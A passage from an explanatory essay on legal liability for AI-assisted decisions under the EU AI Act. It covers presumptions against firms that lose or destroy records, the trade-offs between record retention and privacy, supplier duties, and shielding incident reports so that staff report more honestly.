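| Firm was at fault | 100,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 |
| Firm was not at fault | 0 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

The presumption cuts the gain from destroying an incriminating record from 70,000 to 20,000. To remove the remaining gain, the court would also need to punish deliberate destruction. If it could prove intent only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 40,000. The presumption also gives a blameless firm a strong reason to look after its records, but the firm pays heavily if it loses them.

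A presumption also doesn't help when the court believes a forged record. It might even encourage forgery, because a firm could no longer safely say that it had no record.

### Privacy, cost and innocent loss

The reason for a presumption against the lettings firm is that the missing record would have shown what happened. That reason holds even if keeping the record would not have prevented the harm, which answers the objection that poor record-keeping did not cause it. The Commission applied reasoning similar to that objection in its withdrawn proposal. Failing to file a document would not have triggered the proposal's presumption about causation, because the failure was unlikely to have affected what the AI produced.

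Keeping records longer creates a privacy risk, because a letting agent's files may contain tenants' bank statements and family details that a hacker could steal. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the Act's six-month minimum as a legal baseline for deciding how long to keep logs. As a compromise, the firm could keep a brief record of the score, software version, reviewer and time for several years, but delete the full application sooner. It could also keep a code computed from the application, so that a tenant could later prove that her own copy matches the one the firm received.

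The records a firm has to keep should depend on what is at stake. *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation by Devillier, a member of the expert group, lists four considerations: the type and size of the risk, other ways to obtain the information, technical feasibility, and cost. So a firm using AI to decide who gets a home should keep better records than one using it to suggest paint colours.

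A two-person lettings firm may have no technical staff and no control over its supplier's logs. Suppliers could help by automatically creating the necessary record and giving the firm a copy. If a supplier holds the only copy and loses it, it would be fairer to presume against the supplier than against the firm. But the firm should not escape its duty to keep records by choosing a supplier that keeps none.

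A firm can also lose records innocently, for example in a fire or a cyberattack, so it should be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as emails or a witness. A court can consider the pattern of the loss, since a flood that destroys a whole server is less suspicious than a gap of one afternoon. Requiring proof of bad intent, as Rule 37(e) does for its most severe measures, would protect innocent firms better, but the tenant would bear the loss whenever she could not prove why the record disappeared.

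### Would protecting reports make people more honest?

People may report what an AI did more honestly if the report cannot be used to punish them. Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents immediately to the provider, and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. But if a clinic reports that its nurse dismissed a warning, the patient gains evidence against the clinic, and the nurse may lose her job. Both the clinic and the nurse therefore have a reason to say only that "the AI system malfunctioned".

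A law could bar courts from using the report as evidence of fault and bar the clinic from dismissing the nurse for making it. The patient would still need access to the pump's log and the clinic's other records, or the clinic could hide damaging facts by putting them in a protected report. The protection should not cover deliberate harm or knowingly false reports. The protection would help the nurse most if she could report directly to the authorities, because the clinic might want to make her a moral crumple zone.

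It is unclear how much this would increase candour. It would not protect the clinic from bad publicity, and the clinic might still worry that the patient would learn from an honest report which records to ask for. Judges have offered lighter sanctions to lawyers who admit using AI, but not predictably enough to show whether leniency leads more lawyers to admit it.

Authorities can also punish false reports. The 2026 regulation that postponed the logging duties also allows the Commission's AI Office to fine companies it supervises for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. These fines could discourage a company from lying about its AI after an incident, but only if the Office asks the right questions and has other records to check the answers against.
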